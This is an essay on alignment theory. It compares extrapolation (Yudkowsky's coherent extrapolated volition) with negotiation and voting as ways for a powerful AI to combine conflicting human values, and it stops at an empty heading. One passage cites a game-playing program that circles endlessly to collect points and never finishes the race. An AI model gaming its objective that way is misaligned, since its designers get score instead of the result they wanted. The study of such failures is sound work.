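# Negotiation and extrapolation as ways to combine conflicting human values in a powerful AI

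## One powerful AI and many sets of human values

Extrapolation and negotiation are two ways of deciding what a very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) should do when the people it affects want different things. Extrapolation means predicting what a person or group would want if they were better informed and more reflective, and acting on that prediction. Negotiation means that the parties keep their own values and reach a settlement through offers and concessions. Both belong to the study of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into a technical part (how to build values into a machine so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to build in, and who has the right to choose them). *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes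 that researchers have mostly worked on an easier case, aligning AI with the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. Newer definitions are broader. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, includes balancing conflicting demands from different groups in its definition of value alignment.

Disagreement about an ordinary product does little harm, because people who want different things can buy different ones. But people cannot choose separate outcomes from an AI that shapes everyone's future. If it has the power to decide how much of the Earth stays forest, everybody will have to live with the same result. Holding the AI back is also a decision, and it favours people who like things as they are. Failing to combine values may be dangerous as well as unfair. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable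 reinforcement learning*, imagines two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own, and a race between them would leave both with less time to check that their systems are safe.

Some writers have hoped to avoid the choice. *Personal Universes* (2019) suggests giving each user their own world instead of seeking a single arrangement for everyone. More modestly, *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that an aligned AI does not have to make everyone agree, since with enough resources groups that disagree could live side by side. Separation would reduce the conflict but not end it, because people also care about things they share and about how others live, and because somebody has to write the rules for how the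 separate worlds interact. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that programmers who begin by granting each individual's wish must get those rules right the first time, because no collective process remains that could rewrite them. Infants pose another problem, since an infant's own wishes might not include growing into a human adult, and most adults would not want an AI to follow only those wishes.

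### What "do what people want" leaves open

The natural instruction to give such a system is to do what people want, but Gabriel finds that this can mean several things even for one person with one machine. An AI could follow instructions literally, but the result may not be what the person wanted, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Similarly, a program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. Following the intention behind the instruction is better, but people intend foolish and harmful things. An AI could instead infer preferences from behaviour, but behaviour reflects ignorance and addiction. People who have had few opportunities also often learn to want little, so a machine studying their choices would mistake resignation for contentment.

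Yudkowsky uses an example to show that what people ask for can differ from what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, and he would have asked for that box had he known. One could therefore define "what people want" as what they would want if they were rational and informed. Gabriel accepts that this would remove many errors, but he raises a difficulty that goes back to David Hume, which is that someone fully informed who reasons well could still have any goal, including harming others. People's wants could also still conflict, since two people who both know where the diamond is may both want it.

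Gabriel objects to building an AI that sets aside what people want and acts on the true morality. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he argues that reasonable people hold contrasting beliefs about value, and that even someone who had discovered the moral truth would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument. Building that truth into an AI would impose it on people who don't accept it. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles among people who continue to disagree.

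### Two questions and two methods

One question is how to improve a single person's values by correcting the errors that person would want corrected. A separate question is how to combine many people's values into one course of action. Discussions of alignment often conflate the two, but extrapolation and negotiation are easier to compare when the questions are kept separate.

In extrapolation, an AI starts with knowledge about a person (beliefs, wishes, habits of reasoning) and facts the person lacks. It models how the person's wishes would change with better information and longer thought, then acts on the predicted wishes. The person need not do anything at any stage. Applied to one individual, this method improves that person's wishes but doesn't combine them with anyone else's. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI act on those extrapolated wishes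 of humankind that agree with one another, does both. The AI would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", and would act on those wishes only where they "cohere rather than interfere". A critic may well accept one of these conditions and reject the other.

Negotiation starts from the parties' present values, a range of possible outcomes, and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't settle. The parties, or agents acting for them, make offers and concessions. They either reach a settlement that each party accepts without having changed its values, or they fail and everyone is left with the disagreement point. Negotiation is thus a way to combine values, a problem Critch separates from aligning a machine with one decision-maker by supposing that engineers have already learned to do the latter and asking how a machine should serve several.

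Negotiation doesn't necessarily correct mistaken beliefs, so two misinformed parties can strike a bargain that both will regret. Extrapolation is meant to correct for such mistakes, but it may leave conflicts unresolved, because two perfectly informed people can want opposite things. A designer could combine the methods by having an AI first predict people's improved values and then bargain, or hold a vote, based on those values.

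### A two-group example

To compare the methods, suppose group A wants to leave wild land alone and restrict how people may alter their own bodies, while group B wants to use the land and let people alter their bodies freely. Each group divides ten points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. A gives 8 to land and 2 to bodily alteration, and B does the reverse. A group that gets everything it wants on an issue scores all the points it gave that issue, and a group that gets half of what it wants scores half of them.

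Splitting both matters evenly gives A 4 points for the land and 1 for bodies, and gives B 1 for the land and 4 for bodies, so each group ends with 5. The points measure only how each group divides its own concern, so a point may not mean as much to A as it does to B.

### Voting, the familiar third method

Most people would first think of settling such a conflict by a vote, in which a counting rule turns ballots into a winner or a ranking. AI developers already do something similar. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, paid annotators compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers fit a scoring function to their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual procedure treats conflicting judgments as noise around one shared opinion, and that when annotators truly disagree,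 it in effect combines their preferences. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, the standard version ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. Under this eighteenth-century voting rule, an option does well if voters tend to prefer it to the other options.

Suppose that A has 60 members and B has 40, and that they vote on each matter separately by simple majority. A wins both votes, so it collects 10 points and B collects none. On bodily alteration, 60 people who care little about the matter defeat 40 for whom it is most of what is at stake, because a vote to restrict counts the same whether it is worth 2 points to the voter or 8. Yudkowsky declines to make CEV a majority vote for a similar reason. He argues that a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might have to yield to a strong and clear one among 10%.

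Majority voting has another defect, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No option is best because the majority's preferences form a cycle.

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that a cleverer rule will not escape trouble of this kind. Arrow asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

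- It works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- It always yields a consistent ranking, with ties allowed but no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Under Arrow's theorem, no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a similar result holds for procedures that only have to pick a winner.

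The last condition is the least obvious, and the two groups can illustrate it. Suppose a ballot offers four packages: A's way on both matters, B's way on both, an exchange in which A gets its way on land and B on bodies, and the reverse of that exchange. Both groups rank the exchange second. Under a Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points to each voter's first, second, third and fourth choices, the exchange wins with 200 points, against 180 for A's way on both. If the ballot offers only those two packages, A's way on both beats the exchange by 60 votes to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about either. So the Borda count can find a compromise that a majority vote misses, but whoever draws up the ballot can influence the result.

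Arrow's theorem is too limited to support some readers' conclusion that the will of the people is an illusion. It covers only rankings, because Arrow held that it makes no sense to add one person's strength of feeling to another's, so methods that use richer information fall outside it. It also does not apply to populations whose preferences follow certain patterns. For example, if an odd number of voters can place the options along one line, and each likes an option less the further it lies from a personal favourite, majority voting produces no circles. But anyone who hopes to settle an AI's conduct by collecting rankings still has to give up one of the five conditions, and should be able to say which.

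### How each method treats the conflict

An AI using extrapolation would predict whether A or B would change its mind if it knew more or reflected longer. A may want bodily alteration restricted chiefly because it believes the procedures make people ill. If that belief is false, a better-informed A would drop the restriction, and the dispute over bodies would end without either group having to compromise. But A may instead think people ought to keep the bodies they were born with, however safe the alternatives. Medical facts hardly bear on that view, so the AI would have to predict whether years of reflection, or of living among people who had altered themselves, would change A's mind. Similarly, B may want the land because it wrongly expects a food shortage, or because it thinks land exists to be used. The AI may predict that one group would come round to the other's view. If it predicts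 that neither would, or that both would and they would switch sides, it would still need a rule for combining what two well-informed but opposed groups want.

In a negotiation, the groups take the 8 and the 2 as given and trade concessions. A cares more about land than bodies, and B cares more about bodies than land, so each can concede the matter it cares less about and do better, by its own reckoning, than if they halved both. Nobody has to decide whether A's points are worth as much as B's, or check whether A is right about the medical risks. If A's objection to bodily alteration rested on a mistake, B would have given up land to remove an objection that an informed A would not have made.

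### Agreement given and agreement predicted

If representatives of A and B sign the exchange, they have agreed to it and either could have refused, whereas an AI that works out that they would sign has only predicted their agreement. Philosophers of the social contract, who justify political rules by showing that people would accept them, have long worked with such predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* separates two steps in these predictions, supposing that someone asked the citizens and supposing that the citizens were better informed or more impartial than they are. A later version of the entry distinguishes the imagined people who choose from the real people who must live under the result.

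Extrapolation always yields predicted agreement, while negotiation may yield actual or predicted agreement, since an AI can either host a bargain or simulate one. For example, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to work out what bargainers would conclude under ideal conditions, and to treat everyone with a stake as present even if the story places them elsewhere. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical contracts cannot bind actual people. If the AI correctly predicts that A would trade away its restrictions on bodily alteration, and immediately acts on that prediction, A has still not agreed to anything.

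## How extrapolation works out what people would want

Fred asked for box A because he wrongly believed it held the diamond. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B could advise him to ask for that box, let him look inside both, hand him box B, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky also mentions letting Fred make his mistake, so that he chooses more carefully next time. Handing him box B involves a small extrapolation, because the helper imagines a Fred who knows where the diamond is and acts on that Fred's choice. This step is easy to mistake for plain helpfulness because the informed Fred is so like the real one.

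Extrapolation has to go much further if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and someone wants to know what kind of powerful AI he would choose to build. Fred would need years of education, and he would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Small differences along the way could produce Freds who would build different machines, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. Yet some of his present wishes bear on the question. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never seen a paperclip.

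Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI might model each person from a complete reading of their brain, and it might have to predict what that person would want after growing up for another fifty years. Yudkowsky calls the predicted wish the person's "volition" and the procedure that produces it a "dynamic". The result depends on which changes the procedure makes to its model of the person, and the 2004 definition lists them.

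### The definition phrase by phrase

Even correcting a simple factual mistake, as "knew more" does in the diamond example, can fail to show clearly what someone would want. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant when box A turns out to be empty.

Imagining that people "thought faster" corrects for poor solutions as well as false beliefs. Someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, with more brainpower, and accepts that this may make the result harder for the person to understand.

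The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" means that extrapolation changes people's characters as well as correcting their mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI that could read Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred and that he made up this justification. It might also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who does not hate, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, Fred would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. In effect, Fred's wishes about his own character overrule his wish to kill.

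The phrase "had grown up farther together" is included because people influence how others develop. A prediction of how someone would develop in isolation would miss the arguments and friendships that change people's minds, and the social pressures that make them kinder. The AI therefore has to model these influences. It can leave some out, since people might not want the most appealing trash television to shape their predicted selves.

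The other phrases govern how the AI uses these predictions. It should act where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges", meaning that humanity's possible futures lead to the same wish. Where the wish depends on decisions that people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. The requirement that wishes "cohere" concerns agreement between people, but does not establish that they would agree. The AI should also extrapolate people and interpret the result as they would wish. Before it works out what Fred wants, it must work out which of his desires he wants it to count. It may also rewrite or replace its own procedure if people turn out to want that.

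### When to act on a prediction

Yudkowsky provisionally proposes three measures of how far the AI should trust a prediction. Spread is how unpredictable your wish is. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can compute. Muddle is how much your wishes contradict each other, as when you would reject the banana if you got it and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

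Someone with inconsistent preferences can still be helped. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later online explanation of the proposal, describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could offer all three options at once, or point out the circle and ask again. If that didn't work, the helper could let the person choose the toppings and make sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

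Yudkowsky would allow only short-distance extrapolation between friends, because people predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering for each other's good. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision stands. Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate further. It would need relatively little agreement to prevent something specific, and could heed a warning from extrapolated selves whom people today would barely understand. It would need much more agreement, and a more reliable prediction, to steer everyone towards something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

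This asymmetry affects the two groups in the earlier example differently. Group A wants to prevent the use of wild land and the free alteration of bodies, so its requests would need less agreement than a request from B for the AI's active help. But B's opposition also counts, and Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to counter than to create. If both groups kept their positions after extrapolation, the AI might do nothing about either matter, and people would have to settle the dispute without it.

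If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. But it does not need to predict each individual exactly. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, the AI is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition, and that might be enough to justify emergency measures. Greater detail is also risky, because a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person. Banning such simulations would limit the AI's accuracy and could bias its predictions in ways that are hard to detect.

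### Reasons to extrapolate before settling anything

One reason to extrapolate is that people's present values may contain serious errors. Yudkowsky compares the United States of 1800 with that of 2000. Many people in 1800 regarded slavery as normal, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Later generations may be equally appalled by something that seems harmless today. An example on Arbital has ancient Greeks programming a powerful AI with their own ideals, which commits the future to glorious deaths in battle. A negotiated settlement among those Greeks might have been fair, but it would have preserved the ideal of dying gloriously in battle.

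Writing down better principles is not a safe alternative to extrapolation. Yudkowsky estimates that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a list of ten commandments would omit nearly everything people care about. An AI following such a list might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Extrapolation is meant to find the omitted values in people and to identify in advance any rules they would come to regret.

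A second aim is to give programmers no more say than anyone else. Yudkowsky wants a principle that does not depend on agreeing with him, so he imagines al-Qaeda members who are building a superintelligent AI and are wise enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, but they could advise him to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would think if he knew more, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky takes that advice himself, but he admits that programmers would still choose the starting procedure and that different reasonable choices might lead to different futures.

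He also hoped that CEV would give people less reason to fight over the AI. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure or with one in between, but they could agree on a method for finding the mass. Similarly, people with opposed values might agree to extrapolate what everyone would want, if they agree before anyone knows the answer.

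A reader disputes this in a comment on the Arbital page. If everyone's wishes count equally, almost all the researchers, investors and regulators who now shape AI lose influence, and they are among the people best placed to resist. Someone rich might propose weighting people by their present influence, while others might want to count the dead or future generations. The reader concedes that great wealth would ease the conflict for people who only want pleasant lives, but says it would not satisfy those who care how the whole world goes. CEV may therefore reduce the fight over values but start another over whose values to count.

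### Why not begin with a compromise?

Negotiation would also give programmers no special say, so one could start with a negotiated settlement and let people improve it later. Yudkowsky rejects that order because he distinguishes rules from meta-rules, which are the rules for making and changing rules.

Yudkowsky realises partway through the 2004 essay that he has been describing coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as two things. One is an arrangement that people might live under, with a few background rules that anyone could learn and no attempt to manage the details of individual lives. The other is a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people want. The procedure might lead to a constitution, a legislature, or something that involves no extrapolation at all. Yudkowsky would like to live in a world where people have to compromise over its rules, but he does not want compromise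 built into the starting procedure.

Yudkowsky wanted a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to replace the starting procedure outright, because compromise is itself a meta-rule, and people could hardly remove it if they had to compromise over its removal. Suppose a system settles every disagreement by giving each side part of what it wants. If nearly everyone comes to favour a better method but a few people want to keep the old one, the system will keep part of the old method, and the next attempt at reform will meet the same obstacle. For the same reason, Yudkowsky demoted his own rule about "no" and "yes". It might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if it did not make that procedure too hard to improve.

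The argument shows that a built-in compromise would be hard to remove, which is a fault only if people ought to remove it. A minority that expects a large majority to ignore its interests may want compromise entrenched for that reason. Yudkowsky replies that programmers who entrench a protection are deciding for humanity, and that people could add a bill of rights themselves when they first rewrite the procedure. But programmers also make a decision when they allow a strong majority to rewrite the procedure, and that decision leaves the minority dependent on what the majority turns out to want.

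### The ideal adviser in moral philosophy

Philosophers extrapolated people's wishes long before anyone proposed that a machine should do it. They started from the idea that getting what you want can be bad for you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. If what is good for her depends on her desires, it seems to depend on the desires she would have if she were informed.

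Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 trace this idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a person's good as what they would desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of each available action. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed a related theory in which right and wrong depend on how a fully informed, impartial "ideal observer" would react. Richard Brandt first adopted a view like Firth's and later developed an account of a person's own good based on informed desires.

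Peter Railton refined this approach in 1986, because an informed person's desires can be the wrong guide for someone who lacks the information. If you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but a version of you who already knows the time has no desire to look it up. Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want. Michael Smith defended a comparable account of reasons for action in 1994, and in 1995 Connie Rosati named theories like Railton's, which concern a person's good, "Ideal Advisor" theories.

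Most of these philosophers wanted to say what makes something good for a person, so a single convincing counterexample could refute a theory. Muehlhauser and crazy88 argue that CEV faces a lower standard, because an AI needs only a good enough estimate of what people value. Supporters of CEV have also made claims that this defence does not cover. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* defines what is right, for a given speaker, as the result of extrapolating that speaker's present mind. The definition uses the present mind so that taking a pill that makes you want to kill people would not make killing right. Because this is a theory of what "right" means, it has to answer the philosophers' objections in full.

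### Too many possible advisers

Sobel raised four objections to ideal advisers in 1994, though he defended idealisation in 2009. One objection is that a person has too many ideal advisers. Your informed self at 20 may give different advice from your informed self at 60, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one.

Two more objections concern experience. Perhaps nobody can judge certain lives without living them, and living as a monk may leave a person unable to judge a gambler's life fairly. An adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life is not the same as living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI could instead model several versions of the person, who would vote and trade with one another, so no single adviser would have to live every life.

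A commenter on their post, evidently Yudkowsky, questions whether living a life always improves one's judgement of it. Someone addicted to heroin thinks heroin is a very good idea, but few people would want an AI to give them heroin because of that opinion. The commenter proposes that an adviser use an accurate model of possible lives and judge them by the person's present values, without taking on every desire that each life would create.

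Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, finds the same multiplicity in the idealising procedure itself. Two versions of you might read every book and hear every argument in different orders and end up with different values. It is also unclear what counts as learning. Suppose a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists, and you, now an altruist, would be glad of the change after reading it. Knowing every fact about the novel's effects would not tell you whether to regard it as an insight or as a kind of brainwashing. Under Arbital's proposal, the AI would distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change minds, such as a spiralling pattern that hijacks the brain, by applying conditions that the person would endorse. That helps with the spiral, but the novel is harder because the reader may endorse it only afterwards.

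A person's own views about how to reflect may not settle which procedure to use, because people are often as divided about that as about anything else. Asking their idealised selves to choose the procedure is circular. Yudkowsky described a version of this problem in 2004, noting that one cannot define wisdom as whatever one would call wisdom if one were wiser. He proposed starting with changes that do not presuppose wisdom, such as more knowledge and faster thought, then asking what the improved person means by wisdom, and repeating. Carlsmith doubts that a person's approval of each step proves much, since a process that made someone value paperclips could also convince them that it had improved their understanding.

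The best reply is that the many advisers may still agree about a good deal. Carlsmith observes that hardly any plausible idealised version of a person would want to devote every resource to eating bricks. An AI built on CEV would act where the advisers agree and leave options open elsewhere. The choice of procedure then matters less, though someone must still decide which procedures are plausible enough to consult.

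### An adviser unlike the person

Sobel's fourth objection is that an adviser who has known a far better existence might see the actual person's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. According to the comment attributed to Yudkowsky, this happens because people feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, so the adviser would experience the ordinary life as a terrible loss. An AI could construct an adviser that judges outcomes without comparing them to its own position, and that knows how the actual person would experience them. Such an adviser would see an improvement in the person's life as a gain. The answer seems sound, but it makes the adviser less human, which raises a different worry.

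Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world contains patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, and it can explain their appeal only by saying that they are a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. It insists that choosing a field of happy puppies instead would be an enormous mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether this version of himself has understood something precious or has simply become an alien.

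Yudkowsky's measure of distance is meant for such cases. The AI would give little weight to a positive instruction that nobody today could understand, but would still listen to a warning from the galactic adviser. One could also extrapolate in small steps and have the partly improved person approve each one. But caution about distance works against moral growth. Many people in 1800 would have found the moral views of 2000 outrageous, and perhaps some of those views incomprehensible. The more heavily an AI discounts strange conclusions, the more of our errors it will retain, but if it discounts them only lightly, it may act on a strange instruction such as filling the world with mirrors.

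### Why the adviser should count

A person might have no reason to follow the advice of even a single, comprehensible adviser. According to Norlin's (1995) review of Rosati's article, Rosati starts from the requirement that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu (1997) describes a further step in the argument, which is that a full-information theory identifies people with their present motives, but people may have ideals that conflict with those motives, so the theory cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replies by counting personal ideals among the motives, as CEV does when it considers who people wish they were.

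David Enoch's 2005 article "Why Idealize?" questions the need for an adviser. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to repair. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for that person, Enoch sees no reason to correct them, unless there is already a right answer that the corrected desires are supposed to match.

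Sobel replies with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, testers might clean the person's palate between samples, make sure the person is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They want the taster to know what each flavour is really like, and they can want this without believing that one flavour is best regardless of what the taster likes. In the same way, information helps a person choosing between lives to know what each life is really like. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that a theory basing a person's good on that person's attitudes must idealise those attitudes, but that most of its defenders do so in the wrong way.

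Sobel's reply is convincing for "knew more", since a person can be misinformed about both the diamond and the ice cream. It gives less support to the phrase about becoming the people we wish we were. Fred may fully understand what killing Steve would be like. CEV gives priority to his wish to be free of hatred, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about one's desires should override the desire itself. Michael Smith had similarly argued that theories that base reasons on desire have no ground for preferring second-order desires to whichever desire is stronger. Yudkowsky can answer that Fred would come to regret the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. But that regret belongs to a Fred whose hatred the extrapolation has already reduced.

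Carlsmith ends by treating idealised selves as candidate advisers whom a person may follow or ignore. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be a villain like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self and the process that produced it. Yudkowsky likewise denies that CEV has moral authority, and says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match its results. A person can decline an adviser's recommendation, but if an AI has already acted on it, someone who disagrees still has to live with what the AI did.

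### A task for a later AI

Yudkowsky came to think CEV was unsuitable for the first powerful AI. Arbital presents it as a target for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with something very complicated. The AI would have to pursue an open-ended mission on its own, and terms such as "know more" involve many value judgements. Programmers might first have to build an AI that learns what people mean by their instructions, and then instruct it to carry out CEV. Arbital therefore recommends starting with an AI limited to some relatively simple task that removes the immediate danger. People could agree in advance to attempt CEV next.

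Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in a note he added to the page in 2023. Another writer had found a potentially fatal flaw in one proposed way of combining people's extrapolated wishes, and Yudkowsky agreed that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably shouldn't try, even with a long time to deliberate.

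## Whether people's values would agree after reflection

Extrapolation removes the need to bargain only to the extent that reflection would lead people to agree. Writers on AI make very different predictions about how much agreement it would produce.

### Three sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from false beliefs. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine two people who argue over legalising euthanasia only because they disagree about how it would affect society. They would agree if both knew the effects.

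Other disagreements come from poor reasoning. A member of group B might hold that adults may do as they like with their own bodies, yet want to ban one procedure because it looks strange. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such an error "transparent" if the person who made it would recognise it once somebody pointed it out.

People may also have different basic values, as when one person thinks a forest has worth apart from any use and another thinks land exists to be used. Extrapolation can remove disagreements that come from false beliefs or transparent errors, but it can't resolve differences in basic values the same way, because neither side is making a mistake that the other could point out. CEV also imagines people becoming who they wish they were and growing up together. Either change might alter their basic values, but not necessarily in the same direction. If A's members wish they were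 more reverent and B's members wish they were more daring, granting both wishes would move the groups further apart.

Correcting mistakes can also uncover disagreements. Suppose half of group A opposes bodily alteration because it believes the procedures cause illness, while the other half thinks people should keep the bodies they were born with. The group looks united until someone corrects the false belief, and then it splits. So open disagreement today is a poor guide to how much disagreement an AI would find after extrapolation.

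### Grounds for expecting agreement

One reason to expect agreement is that human minds are alike. Yudkowsky argues that people overlook how much emotional psychology they share because every conversation takes it for granted. Someone who drafts ten commandments for an AI, for example, relies on readers with human feelings to fill in what the commandments leave out. Yudkowsky gives a related answer to people who think most of humanity is too rotten to extrapolate. They are comparing humanity with something nicer, and their idea of it came from a human brain. He guesses that extrapolation could draw that idea out. His answer shows that some people have the better standard in them, but not that everyone does.

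The history of moral opinion is another reason to expect agreement. Defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about enslaved people, and anyone who gave up those claims lost much of the case for slavery. Views on civil rights, the position of women and sexual ethics have also changed greatly, and in many countries they have changed in the same direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill present evidence for this argument, though they are not persuaded by it. According to the World Values Survey, societies generally become more secular and value self-expression more as they industrialise and then move to knowledge-based economies. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. If education and better information caused these changes, more of both might bring people's values closer still.

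CEV also needs less agreement than its critics sometimes suppose. The Alignment Forum version of Arbital's page on CEV suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but disagree about the best pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips without intervening in their choice of toppings. Even in 2004, Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single grand moral theory for everyone to discover.

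The same page considers two people who ask for juice when a helper can carry only one kind. The helper should bring a kind that both like or, if there is none, one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, perhaps flipping a coin to decide who gets their preference. This is sensible, but the coin flip is a rule for choosing between conflicting wishes, not a part of extrapolation. The helper needs it because knowing more about the two people did not produce an agreement.

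Even the agreement about survival may be narrower than it looks. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, argues that "prevent human extinction" is widely accepted only while it stays abstract. Anyone who turns it into a plan must decide what sacrifices are acceptable now and which parts of human life have to survive, and many cultures rank some sacred values above survival. This is a serious difficulty for an AI that has to choose between ways of protecting people that require large sacrifices, but less serious for one that only has to refrain from destroying them.

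### Agreement that runs out

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. By this they mean motivated to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone does not have this motivation if they fight poverty, believing this is best, but would carry on after learning that something else was better. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such widespread, accurate and motivating convergence is unlikely, and they argue that present agreement is weak evidence for it.

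People with very different outlooks now agree that health and wealth are good, but often because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants would both cure diseases today. With enough technology, the first might steer lives towards a uniform bliss with hardly any wants, which the second would regard as a loss. The two could work together on many improvements before reaching a point where the next step towards one ideal rules out the other.

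People also change their values under pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under heavy pressure, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, but that agreement with their neighbours did not begin with independent reflection. People have also reflected very little so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from one spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

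Past moral change is hard to interpret for similar reasons. People today judge past changes in values by the values those changes produced, so they would approve wherever the changes had led. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them won wars or grew rich, and neither cause will necessarily persist once machines do most of the work. Excluded groups also won many reforms by protesting and organising for themselves, which chickens cannot do and digital minds designed never to complain could not do either.

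#### If there are moral truths

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If moral realism is correct, careful thinkers might all arrive at the same truths, much as they do in arithmetic. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that realism makes convergence more likely. But they expect the true morality to strike most people as weird or even alien, and they doubt that people would act on it.

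Philosophers disagree about whether a moral belief necessarily motivates the person who holds it. Internalists think it does. If so, people who suspect that the moral truth would require sacrifices can avoid learning it, as they might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can sincerely believe something is wrong and feel no less inclined to do it. If so, everyone might agree about what is right and still want what they wanted before, like people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

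An AI that extrapolates wishes can partly solve the internalist's problem by giving its model of a person truths that the real person would avoid. But CEV counts only the changes to people's wishes that they would want counted, and some people might not want this change counted. If the externalists are right, adding these truths may change nothing, because CEV acts on what people would want, and they could know what is right without wanting it.

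#### If there are none

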